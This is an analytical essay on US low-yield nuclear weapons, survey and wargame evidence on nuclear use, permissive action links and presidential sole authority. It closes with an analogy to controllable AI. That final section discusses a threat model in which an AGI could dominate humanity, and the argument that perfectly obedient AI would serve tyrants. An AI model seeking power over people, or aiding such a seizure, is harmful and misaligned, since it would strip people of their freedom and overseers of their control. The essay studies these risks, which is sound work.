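In 1991, just after the Soviet threat to Germany disappeared, two analysts at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, proposed a new use for small nuclear warheads. In *Countering the Threat of the Well-Armed Tyrant*, Thomas Dowler and Joseph Howard asked how the United States would protect an expeditionary force from a dictator with chemical or nuclear weapons. They thought a president would be reluctant to use the existing arsenal on a country like Iraq. They suggested warheads with yields of about 10 tons for buried bunkers, 100 tons for stopping missiles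 and 1,000 tons for the battlefield.

Congress responded in 1993 by banning research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than 5 kilotons. Supporters of the ban wanted to keep a wide gap between nuclear and conventional explosions. Under President George W. Bush, officials complained that the law stopped scientists from even thinking about such weapons, and Congress repealed it in 2003. But Congress then refused to fund most of the work the administration wanted to do. The country did not field another low-yield warhead until more than 15 years after the repeal, which suggests that the ban had mattered less than the lack of political support.

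The B61-12 bomb reopened the question because its accuracy made low-yield settings useful against hard targets. Kristensen points out that all the bombs and cruise missiles in the American arsenal already had such settings, but were too inaccurate for them to be much use against those targets. In 2014 someone asked General Norton Schwartz, who had recently retired as head of the air force, whether better accuracy and lower yield would change how the military thought about using the bomb. "Without a doubt," he answered. He expected these changes to improve the existing weapon and widen the set of targets.

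General James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told PBS NewsHour that the B61-12's lower yield and reduced fallout meant it "likely could be more usable" in the eyes of a president. Kristensen quotes the interview in *General Cartwright Confirms B61-12 Bomb “Could Be More Useable”*.

Critics have repeated that remark ever since, usually without mentioning what Schwartz thought would follow from it. When Kristensen asked him afterwards, Schwartz said he thought the improvements would make use less likely, because adversaries would be more convinced that the United States was willing to use the bomb if it had to. Cartwright and Schwartz could both be right, because the improvements could make a president more likely to use the bomb in a crisis while also making crises rarer.

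The W76-2, the low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles, came from the same reasoning. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, asserted that Russia might fire a small nuclear weapon early in a war, expecting the United States to back down rather than reply with a large one. It said more low-yield options would "raise the nuclear threshold" by removing any advantage Russia saw in this.

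Physics Today's *The US doesn’t need new low-yield nuclear weapons* (2019) explains that the conversion was simple. A modern warhead explodes in two stages, and according to experts, engineers removed or disabled the second, which is far more powerful. The House of Representatives voted to deny money for deployment, but the Senate voted to provide $19 million and its position prevailed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the navy received a small number of the warheads in the 2020 fiscal year. *United States nuclear weapons 2022* (2022) estimates that there were about 25, compared with more than 1,500 of the standard version.

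### What the United States has fielded by late 2026

Kristensen and Korda report that production and forward deployment of the B61-12, a precise, low-yield bomb, finished in 2024. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that about 100 American tactical bombs are at bases in Europe, so the B61-12 is already in use in the sense that it is deployed.

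The US government still wanted some high-yield bombs after precision had made smaller explosions possible. The next model, the B61-13, is as accurate as the B61-12, but *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* puts its yield at about 360 kilotons, roughly seven times the B61-12's maximum. Each B61-13 replaces one planned B61-12. The first was finished in 2025, and in September 2026 NNSA (2026), the agency that builds American warheads, announced that it had made the last of the high-yield components the programme needs. NNSA says the bomb is for attacking "certain harder and large-area military targets", against which accuracy is a poor substitute for yield.

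A nuclear-armed cruise missile for attack submarines is further behind. The 2018 review proposed it. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, partly on the grounds that the W76-2 already filled the role, but Congress revived it. The programme officially began in December 2025, according to Satam (2026), *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile*. In September 2026 the navy awarded five agreements for prototype work to be finished by the end of 2027 (Naval Today, *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes*, 2026). The agreements are worth $743.6 million, and the deadline for a limited deployment is 2032, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Briefing Highlights Space Nuclear Pact* (2026).

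The missile may never reach that stage. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Mauroni (2026), in *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, expects them to cancel it.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

Defenders of small nuclear weapons say that a threat does not deter if nobody would carry it out. Perkovich (2020), in *Critiquing the State Department’s Nuclear Posture Clarification*, accepts much of this. He agrees with the State Department that destroying a large part of Russia in reply to one small explosion would be neither believable nor desirable. He also notes that lower yields are easier to reconcile with the laws of war. But he concludes, as the department did not, that the United States should negotiate away most of its high-yield warheads. If low-yield warheads deter better, it is hard to see why the country needs more than 3,800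 high-yield ones.

The argument assumes that adversaries doubt America's will to use its nuclear weapons because they are too big. Kristensen, in *The Flawed Push For New Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, knows of no evidence that any adversary has counted on American restraint for this reason. In 2017 he counted more than 1,000 American warheads that already had options of 20 kilotons or less. General John Hyten, who then commanded the nuclear forces, said he was surprised by how flexible the plans had become. Defenders of the new weapons answered that almost all of these warheads were on aircraft, which air defences might stop, and that an ally would have to agree before bombs left its territory. The W76-2 avoids both problems because it is carried on a submarine's missile, but that doesn't show that Russian leaders had noticed these weaknesses.

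Wolfsthal thinks Russia and North Korea threaten to use nuclear weapons first because they would lose a long conventional war with the United States, and that a new American warhead doesn't change this, whatever its yield. He considers a case in which Russia destroys an airfield in a Baltic state with a small nuclear weapon. The United States could respond with a nuclear strike on the base in Russia that launched the attack, but Russian leaders would see a nuclear explosion of any size on their soil as a major escalation. It could instead use a nuclear weapon against Russian troops in the Baltics, but the explosion would be on the territory of an ally it is trying to save. Or it could keep fighting with conventional weapons, which Wolfsthal believes would be enough to win.

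Lieber and Press agree that a leader losing a conventional war has strong reasons to escalate, since defeat by the United States usually means prison or death. But they conclude that America needs accurate, flexible weapons to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can fire them. Conventional bombs are not always powerful enough. The largest has the explosive power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear option, so a nuclear weapon can miss by some distance and still destroy its target.

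I think the critics have a better argument than the one they usually make. Precision could raise the chance of nuclear use even if American presidents became no more willing to order it, because another country might fire first. A leader who expects a precise strike to disarm their country has a reason to fire early, or to spread the weapons out and let field commanders launch them. Lieber and Press (2017), an article on attacks against nuclear forces, describes how accuracy and better sensors have undermined the two traditional ways of protecting an arsenal, hardening and concealment. In the earlier article, they concede that American efforts in this direction are inherently threatening to the countries concerned.

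The other objection is that an adversary can't tell from radar whether a submarine-launched missile carries a W76-2 of about 8 kilotons or several warheads of 90 or 455 kilotons. Critics call this the discrimination problem. If Russia assumes the missile carries the larger warheads, it may respond to a small attack as though it were a large one, before any warhead has exploded.

The State Department answered that an adversary can't tell the yield of a bomb on an aircraft either. Perkovich observes that this sounds more like an argument for nuclear disarmament. He finds more persuasive the department's other reply, that a government that has used one nuclear weapon in the hope of keeping the war small has no reason to start an unlimited war because it detects a single missile. I agree, but the reply assumes that radar works and people stay calm. With the proposed cruise missile, an adversary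 might not know whether the weapon was nuclear at all, since a nuclear one would look much like the conventional Tomahawks that the navy fires in most of its wars.

### Why the record since 1945 can't settle it

Nuclear-armed states have had small warheads for about seventy years and have never used one in war. This does not settle whether small weapons make nuclear use more likely, although critics of the usability argument sometimes treat it as an answer. Defenders of small weapons would expect no use because deterrence worked, and opponents can attribute it to the taboo on nuclear use, fear of escalation or luck. States also never spent decades with large nuclear weapons and no small ones, so there is no long period without small weapons to compare with.

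Decades without nuclear use are only weak evidence about whether small nuclear weapons raise the risk, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance of nuclear use was 0.1% a year without small weapons and 0.5% with them. The chance of no use in the 65 years since the Davy Crockett entered service would be 94% in the first case and 72% in the second. The actual record is only 1.3 times as likely under the first assumption as under the second, even though the yearly risk differs by a factor of five. At 5% a year, the chance of no use would have been under 4%. The record is therefore evidence against the view that small nuclear weapons make nuclear use likely in an ordinary year, but few people hold that view.

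Individual decisions provide a little more evidence. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland began secret preparations to move small nuclear weapons to South Vietnam in case an American base at Khe Sanh was about to fall. This is what the critics would predict of a general facing defeat, but President Lyndon Johnson had the work stopped. Two years earlier, scientists advising the Pentagon had studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They found that such weapons would do little against troops scattered under forest, while American bases would make excellent targets if the other side obtained some too.

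In the autumn of 2022, as the Russian army retreated in Ukraine, American officials seriously feared that Russia would use one of its roughly 2,000 tactical nuclear weapons. Russia was close to the situation that Wolfsthal describes, as do Lieber and Press, but it did not use a nuclear weapon. Defenders of the W76-2 can point out that the warhead was at sea by then, while opponents can point to American warnings, Chinese disapproval and the lack of any target in Ukraine worth a nuclear weapon. No public evidence shows which of these mattered.

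I find Fordow the most informative case. Planners want precise nuclear weapons for deeply buried plants like this one, Iran had no nuclear weapons to fire back, and the B61-12 was in service. Yet the United States attacked the plant with conventional bombs in 2025. *A Tactical Nuclear Mindset* rejects the strong version of the argument that conventional precision has made low-yield nuclear weapons obsolete, but the attack on Fordow supports a weaker version. Accuracy makes small nuclear weapons more useful, but it also gives leaders more conventional alternatives, and a leader who has both options will usually choose the conventional one.

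### What surveys have found

Researchers have only one real case of nuclear war to study, as Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* notes, so they have turned to hypothetical crises.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the first well-known survey of this kind, *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Americans read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and the president could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. Both attacks would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack's chance fell to 45%, just over half preferred the nuclear one.

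This result weakens the case for relying on a public taboo to prevent nuclear use. It also bears on precision, because people's support depended on *p*, the chance of success. A majority supported using a nuclear weapon when it offered a real military advantage without killing more people, which is roughly how supporters of precise, low-yield warheads describe them. The experiment doesn't show that lower yield increases support, since the number of deaths was the same in every version participants read.

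In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino varied the number of civilians a nuclear strike would kill. They described a war in which Iran had attacked an American ship, American troops had invaded and the invasion had stalled. The president could march on Tehran and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it when it would kill two million.

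Cutting civilian deaths twentyfold raised support by 8 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If voters are that insensitive to civilian deaths, a president would face little public opposition for a lower yield to remove. A separate group was offered a conventional bombing of Mashhad that would also kill 100,000 people, and about 67% preferred it to the march. That was 11 points more than supported the nuclear strike with the same death toll, which is a rough measure of how much resistance the word "nuclear" added. However, destroying a city to force a surrender is very different from the intended use of a precise warhead, and people answering a questionnaire know that nobody will die.

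Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, came closest to testing this question because they varied the weapons available. They surveyed 208 people about a crisis in which a rival built a military base near their country, a cyberattack followed from an unknown source, and the rival then made a nuclear threat. In some versions, both countries had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In others, both also had two "tailored" types, a precise low-yield weapon and one that disables electronics. At each stage, people could recommend as many responses as they liked.

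The share of participants who recommended nuclear use at some point rose from about 33% when only high-yield weapons were available to about 64% when tailored weapons were added. (I calculated these percentages from Reddie and Goldblum's statistical model.) This is the clearest evidence that smaller nuclear weapons make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. The effect was weaker on people's first choices. The share who ranked a nuclear option first rose only from about 9% to 15%, which could be due to chance. Reddie and Goldblum suggest that tailored weapons lead people to consider nuclear use even when they would prefer another option.

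Recommendations to use high-yield weapons fell at the same time, from about 33% to 20%, so some people evidently chose the smaller weapon instead of the larger one. Roughly, among 100 people, having small weapons available removed about 13 recommendations for large ones and added about 44 for only the tailored types. Total harm falls if each added use does less than about 28% of the harm of a large one. Judged by blast alone, an 8-kiloton warhead would easily fall below that threshold when compared with a 90-kiloton one. But the harm also includes the effects of whatever the other side does next, which the survey can't measure.

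### What happens in wargames

Reddie and Goldblum also built an online game called SIGNAL, in which three players run imaginary countries for five rounds and score points for building towns, gathering resources and keeping territory. Two of the players have nuclear weapons. A high-yield weapon permanently destroys six spaces on the map, and a low-yield weapon destroys one. Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 games, about half of which included the tailored weapons.

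The large effect found in the survey almost disappeared in the game, where adding tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%. The increase was 24% when the last round was excluded, since players might behave differently when nobody can retaliate. Neither increase was statistically significant. The data are compatible with these weapons cutting the odds by a third or raising them by more than half, so the game is better described as uninformative than as evidence of no effect.

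A bigger problem is that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games, whether or not small ones were available, while no real leader has used them in war for eighty years. The players were students and people recruited online, who were competing for points and whose decisions killed no one. They showed so little restraint that the games are a poor test of whether smaller weapons reduce it.

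Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines declassified records of wargames that the American government held from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, with military officers and senior officials as players. The players were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the survey respondents of the 2010s. The army had its largest variety of small warheads in this period, so their availability didn't overcome the players' caution. But Pauly could not compare the same crisis with and without small weapons, and officials may be more careful when they know colleagues are watching than when they decide alone.

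In 1983 the Pentagon ran a secret war game called Proud Prophet, in which the defence secretary and the country's senior general took part. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who was there, later wrote that limited nuclear strikes in the game, meant to bring the Soviet side to its senses, led to all-out nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation's *Learning to Love the Bomb?* objects that nobody has ever fought a limited nuclear war, and that the belief that one must escalate out of control is an assumption. That's true, but the opposite belief is an assumption too. The break-even figure of 28% allows only a modest chance of escalation to a much larger exchange, so this uncertainty weakens the case for small weapons more than the case against them.

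Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020) describes a war game that the Obama administration's National Security Council played in 2016. In the game, Russia invaded a Baltic state, began losing to NATO, and fired a low-yield nuclear weapon. A group of deputies played first. Colin Kahl, the vice president's national security adviser, argued that Russia had broken a taboo of more than seventy years and that the United States could turn the whole world against Russia by continuing to fight with conventional weapons. The group eventually agreed with him.

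About a month later their bosses played the same crisis. Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, insisted that the United States had to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, or its allies would stop trusting its promises. Others agreed, but they had trouble choosing a target. A strike on Russia might provoke one on America, and a strike on Russian troops in the Baltics would kill the people NATO was defending. They settled on Belarus, which had taken no part in the fighting. The W76-2 did not yet exist. The two groups had the same weapons to choose from but disagreed about what America's allies would believe afterwards.

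## Whether locks on nuclear weapons led to wider deployment

Coded locks might increase the "use" of nuclear weapons in the sense that more weapons are dispersed, meaning moved out of central storage to forces in the field, and kept ready to fire. Official records support only part of the account usually given as evidence for this effect, which is that President John F. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons for NATO allies' forces in 1961 and started again in 1962, the year he ordered permissive action links (PALs).

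### The always/never dilemma

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the always/never dilemma, the difficulty of ensuring that nuclear weapons always work when validly ordered and never go off otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use but can make a valid order more likely to fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a missile works 95% of the time and that in a war its unlocking code would reach the crew 80% of the time. The lock then cuts the chance that a valid order produces an explosion from 95% to 76%. Whether the lock is worth having depends on whether one worries more about a failed order in wartime or a theft or mutiny in peacetime.

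The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, worried more that units would be unable to carry out an order to fire. A lock was one more part that could break. An enemy would also attack headquarters and radio links early in a war, so a unit about to be overrun might not receive the code to unlock its weapons.

Before PALs existed, the United States controlled its nuclear weapons mainly by having a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, hold them apart from the people who would drop them. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues found, in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (1975), that officials relaxed civilian custody with surprising speed as the Soviet threat grew. In one such step, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the Commission began in 1956 to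 appoint ships' captains as its custodians, so the same officer held a bomb on behalf of the civilians and commanded the ship that carried it. In 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower gave the armed forces custody of all dispersed weapons, which brought their share of the stockpile to about 82%.

Allied forces were also becoming more ready to fire. In 1960 NATO's commander put allied aircraft on alert carrying complete American nuclear weapons. For some missiles, an American officer held one launch key and an allied officer held the other, so American custody depended on a single key. A congressional subcommittee under Chet Holifield toured the bases late that year and was appalled. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, later recalled a lone young American sentry guarding foreign aircraft loaded with American bombs. The subcommittee recommended PALs on all nuclear weapons in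 NATO Europe.

Locks were therefore introduced in response to forward deployment that had already begun. It is still unsettled whether they made the next round of deployment larger.

### Wiesner's memorandum

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how quickly the government could fit locks to the weapons in Europe and what it would cost. Wiesner's reply of 29 May 1962, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), set out four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

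1. stop a single deranged individual from firing a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign government that seized it.

He thought existing safeguards already met the first aim at least partly. Meeting the fourth would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if somebody tried to bypass the lock. The best equipment then available would give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis.

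The equipment varied by weapon. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. For artillery shells and short-range missiles, crews would keep the arming plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, which was too small for the hardware and might be deployed close to the front.

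He gave Kennedy five options.

| Weapons to be locked | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except for British forces based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The above, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
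| The above, plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the last option on 6 June. It cost more than twice as much as locking only the allies' weapons, but it guarded against unauthorised use by American troops as well. It probably also made the locks easier to explain to allies, who would otherwise have been the only ones under suspicion.

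Wiesner answered the military's objection by arguing that the locks were simple enough that they should not make the weapons less reliable, and that the government could decide who held the code. If circumstances demanded, it could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapons in the field, which would make them as ready for use as they had been without locks. This assurance made locks acceptable to people who feared delay, but it also meant that the locks added little protection once the government had released the code.

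### What Kennedy stopped and what he resumed

Eisenhower approved his last dispersal plan on 16 January 1961, four days before he left office. In February the Atomic Energy Commission told Kennedy it would hold the plan until he had reviewed it. On 20 May Kennedy released the weapons for American forces and kept the freeze only on additional weapons for allied forces. Production was so far behind schedule that deliveries would have been slow in any case.

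The freeze on allied weapons lasted until April 1962. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted dispersals until plans to install PALs were under way. The order of events is consistent with that account. In March, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, asked Kennedy to lift the freeze and reported that the Pentagon was urgently developing the locks and had corrected weaknesses in security and custody. Kennedy agreed, and in the same order demanded "maximum effort" to develop and install the locks.

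But these were only plans. When Holifield asked about the locks on 1 May, Gilpatric replied that the government would not install them before the new weapons went out, according to *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). About 500 warheads were already in Europe for allied forces, and he expected roughly 1,580 by July, almost a year before even the cheapest of Wiesner's options could be complete. Only 125 of the new warheads were for strike aircraft. About 900 were for battlefield and air-defence units, whose weapons included several types that could not yet take an electromechanical lock.

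Gilpatric and Bundy gave mainly political reasons for sending the warheads. The United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads, and both men accepted Holifield's complaint that these sales had created a commitment to supply them. Gilpatric admitted that this was the wrong order. He said the United States could not ask German troops to hold part of the front without weapons comparable to those of the troops beside them. Bundy feared that without the warheads NATO might break up into several national nuclear forces. Senator Henry Jackson was unconvinced and called the policy proliferation.

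The military case was weaker. NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, wanted allied aircraft to be able to strike Soviet targets, but Gilpatric conceded that American forces elsewhere already covered about 90% of those targets. He also pointed out that the Soviet troops facing the allies had nuclear weapons.

The Berlin crisis is another possible cause, but it doesn't explain when Kennedy lifted the freeze on allied weapons. In 1961 the Soviet Union threatened Western access to the city, East Germany built the wall, and in October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border. Kennedy kept the freeze throughout and lifted it six months later, when the danger had eased somewhat. The crisis may have made him more willing to release weapons for American forces and more anxious to reassure the Germans.

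On 25 October 1962, the height of the Cuban missile crisis led Kennedy to relax his limits on the nuclear weapons that NATO aircraft could carry on alert. Wiesner's schedule had set June 1963 as the earliest completion date for locks on the bombs for allied alert aircraft.

The prospect of locks probably made it easier for Kennedy to lift the freeze, and it may have shortened the delay. Even without locks, the allies would very likely have received warheads before long, because his officials felt strongly bound by the earlier sales. Kennedy also limited the danger in other ways, by withholding the highest-yield warheads and sending no warheads for Turkey's strike aircraft.

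### How the numbers moved

The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe grew quickly through the first half of the 1960s. By December 1963 there were 60% more tactical weapons in Western Europe than in 1961. In May 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told NATO ministers that more than 5,900 were there and that 1,800 more would arrive within a year, bringing the total to roughly double the level of January 1961. In September 1966 he said the total was approaching 7,000. These official figures don't fit together exactly, but they all show steep growth.

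Much of this growth was planned before anyone had ordered locks. In March 1961 Gilpatric told Bundy that, under existing plans, American requirements for nuclear weapons would double by 1969. Factories were producing warheads for plans made in the 1950s, and allied units were finishing their training on weapons they had already bought.

A plan the Pentagon updated in January 1964 offers some evidence that locks encouraged dispersal. In it, weapons for allied forces nearly tripled from the previously authorised level, while those for American forces on foreign soil fell slightly. Locks could explain this pattern, because fear of unauthorised use was greatest for weapons meant for allied forces. But the older commitments would have produced the same pattern, and the State Department thought, when it reviewed an earlier version of the plan, that nearly all the weapons for allied forces fulfilled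 those commitments.

Later events fit the lock theory badly. In June 1965 President Lyndon Johnson set the first fixed ceiling on nuclear weapons in Europe, and the same order required PALs on all of them as soon as practicable. The Joint Chiefs objected in 1966 that the ceiling was arbitrary, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders kept it. The number of weapons there therefore levelled off as locks were becoming more common. Today the United States has much better locks but only about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe. Locks may permit wide deployment, but they don't seem to make governments want it much more.

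Even if locks had caused all of the growth, they might still have made unauthorised use less likely. The break-even reasoning for air strikes also applies here, as long as the chance of unauthorised use is small for each weapon. The planned rise from 500 to 1,580 warheads for allied forces was 3.2-fold, so the locks needed to remove more than about 68% of the risk per weapon to lower the total risk. A working lock could plausibly do that against one disturbed soldier, but it might not against an allied government that had seized a base and had weeks to take the weapons apart.

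This calculation applies only after the locks are in place. After dispersal resumed but before the locks arrived, more warheads were in the field with no new locks to offset them. PALs also do little to prevent accidents, and Johnson warned in June 1964 that excessive stockpiles abroad could make a nuclear accident more likely.

### Twenty years of imperfect locks

The armed forces adopted PALs much more slowly than Wiesner's timetable implied. In 1974, ten years after the programme was due to finish, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger found that some tactical nuclear weapons still had none. According to the Department of Defense history, a presidential order of July 1976 again required PALs on the weapons in NATO Europe. In 1981 about half the weapons there still had only mechanical locks.

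The best-known dispute concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in silos in the United States. In the 1960s McNamara ordered a coded switch for it, meant to prevent a launch without a number from higher command. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the air force had set the number to eight zeros and that the crews knew this. He said the practice lasted until 1977. The air force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair stood by his account, and no public record has settled the matter.

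If Blair was right, the air force met the demand for a lock while avoiding the delay a secret code might cause. The navy resisted more openly. For more than three decades, the crews of its missile submarines could launch their missiles without a code from outside, because commanders feared losing contact with them in a war. These submarines were among the most heavily armed and most constantly ready weapons the United States had, so weapons did not need locks to be kept at high readiness.

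The slow adoption also makes it hard to treat 1962 as the year nuclear weapons became controllable. American deployment in Europe peaked in 1971, when the locks were still incomplete. Officials may have overestimated their protection, and a safeguard can lead to risk compensation if people believe in it, even if it hardly works. But these records show little sign that the Joint Chiefs wanted more weapons in Europe because of PALs, and they had asked for more before the locks existed.

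### Whether to share the locks

In *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), Feaver warned that outside help with PALs could encourage newer nuclear states to keep their weapons assembled and ready to fire, because they would no longer depend on storing the parts separately. A government with a few bombs can keep each bomb's nuclear core in a different place from the rest of the weapon. A thief then has to raid two places, and a rogue officer needs help from the people guarding the other part. This method is crude, but it works without electronics.

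The newer state might then have better protection against a disturbed soldier but less time to stop a mistaken order in a crisis. It might also put its weapons on mobile launchers, where they would be harder for an attacker to destroy but might be easier for thieves or rebels to reach. This is the strongest case against locks because it concerns countries that don't already have thousands of assembled weapons in the field.

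Agnew drew the opposite conclusion. He told The New York Times in 2007 that the United States should help any country that acquired nuclear weapons to lock them, and that the secrecy rules preventing this were nonsense. Refusing to help a country that already has nuclear weapons doesn't remove them, and if its government would assemble them in a crisis anyway, it is better for them to have locks.

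*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares four American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology. The United States shared information about PALs with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on warhead security in the 1990s. The United States did not provide comparable technology to China in the 1990s or to Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Ding found that American officials favoured sharing with both countries and that a lack of technical cooperation was the obstacle, so Feaver's warning does not seem to explain why the technology was not shared.

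The early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain the idea without revealing much about their warheads. Modern PALs are built into the warhead's design, so scientists helping another country fit them may need to know how its weapons work and may have to disclose something about their own. Russian and American scientists had built up enough trust to find ways around this. Chinese and Pakistani scientists had no similar relationship with the American laboratories, and Pakistani officials had reason to fear that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

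Ding's cases show why help with locks was not given, but not how that help would have affected readiness. Pakistan later said it had developed its own code locks, and it has also built a short-range nuclear missile for use against an Indian invasion. Feaver feared this combination. But Pakistan had a strong reason to want the missile regardless of its locks, because India's conventional army is much larger.

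The obstacle Ding identified is getting worse between the United States and China. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the two countries on the subject. Experts from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the history of PALs that later cooperation can depend on experts having already worked together, and applies this lesson to AI.

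### Central control and limited war

Locks might also affect a president's decision to fire nuclear weapons. A limited nuclear strike requires firing some weapons while holding back all the others. In 1961, when the Kennedy administration began to plan for this kind of control, one of its first recommendations was to forbid local commanders to use nuclear weapons without the president's authority, even in self-defence. By October 1964 McNamara was considering three kinds of nuclear use short of general war, from a demonstration with a few low-yield weapons to a battle lasting weeks. Such plans made little sense if a local commander could start a larger war on his own.

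Blair, Philippe and Weiner explain in *Right of Launch* (2020) that when a president chooses a limited option, crews now receive a code that unlocks particular missiles for particular targets. The crews have the keys to fire other missiles but can't arm them. This makes the limited options that Nixon asked for in 1974 easier to carry out as intended, and a president who trusts the system may be somewhat more willing to choose one. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since the codes came into service, so there is no evidence of how large this effect is.

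Blair and colleagues doubt that the president would keep control after the first strike. A missile might fail, or Russia might strike back while the president was in a helicopter with poor communications. To prepare for this, the president could release codes for further attacks in advance, or a universal code that unlocks every land-based and submarine missile. Command centres and crews could then launch without hearing from the president again. Revoking that ability would require new codes, which take about a day to install at a missile base and possibly weeks to reach a submarine.

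A president could refuse to release the universal code, and nobody knows how crews would behave if they had it. The argument is still persuasive, because every reason to release the code early is also a reason to fear that a later order won't get through. The Joint Chiefs raised the same objection in the early 1960s. Wiesner's assurance that codes could be sent to the field had the same weakness, because they would be sent during a crisis, when unauthorised use was most likely.

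### The person who holds the code

A PAL doesn't protect against misuse by people who have the code. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. This policy, known as sole authority, is older than the locks. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, traces its first formal statement to 1948, fourteen years before Kennedy ordered PALs, and notes that the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. Kennedy said in 1962 that presidents had this power because of history, not logic. In 1948 the policy depended on officers obeying it, but with locks, an officer who disobeys may also be unable to fire.

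This makes a president's decision not to use nuclear weapons much harder to override, but it doesn't prevent a bad decision to use them. Knight-Boyle lists the common worries that a president may be ill, drunk or erratic, and may have only minutes to decide. In a poll she cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president having sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The security of the codes that identify a president also depends on people being careful. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, the FBI recovered his from a hospital bin.

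Locks do leave one older check in place, because crews still have to carry out the order and can refuse one they believe is illegal. In Nixon's last days in office, Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal power to add this check on the president, whom the official safeguards did not cover.

Engineers could build a system that needed codes from two officials, so giving one person sole authority is a political choice. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary and the attorney general should have to certify any order to use nuclear weapons first. Defenders of sole authority reply that requiring a second signature could cause a fatal delay or make an enemy doubt that the United States would respond. This argument is strong when enemy missiles are already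 on their way, but much weaker when the United States is considering a first strike, because there would usually be time to find a second official.

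## Where controllable AI resembles these weapons

A nuclear lock does not protect against the person who holds the code. The philosopher Simon Friederich made a similar point about AI in *Symbiosis, Not Alignment* (2023). A completely aligned system, he wrote, "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is", so it would serve a tyrant as faithfully as it would serve anyone else. Several writers have since argued that research meant to make AI safe could make deliberate harm easier.

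### How alignment could make misuse possible

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at practically every intellectual task, could dominate humanity if it tried. This is the usual reason to fear a misaligned AGI, since power would help it achieve almost any goal. But if the AGI instead pursues the goals of one group of people, those goals may not protect anyone outside the group. They argue that anyone who thinks an AGI could overpower humanity for its own purposes should accept that its operators could use it to do the same.

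The rest of the argument is that would-be tyrants need an obedient AI. Seizing a country takes many steps, and an AI with other goals would probably spoil the plan at one of them. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. If the AI carries out each step as intended 95% of the time, the plan succeeds about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. This small gain in reliability raises *p*, the chance of success in the decision rule, nearly eightfold. These invented figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, since a careful plotter would check the work and repeat failed steps.

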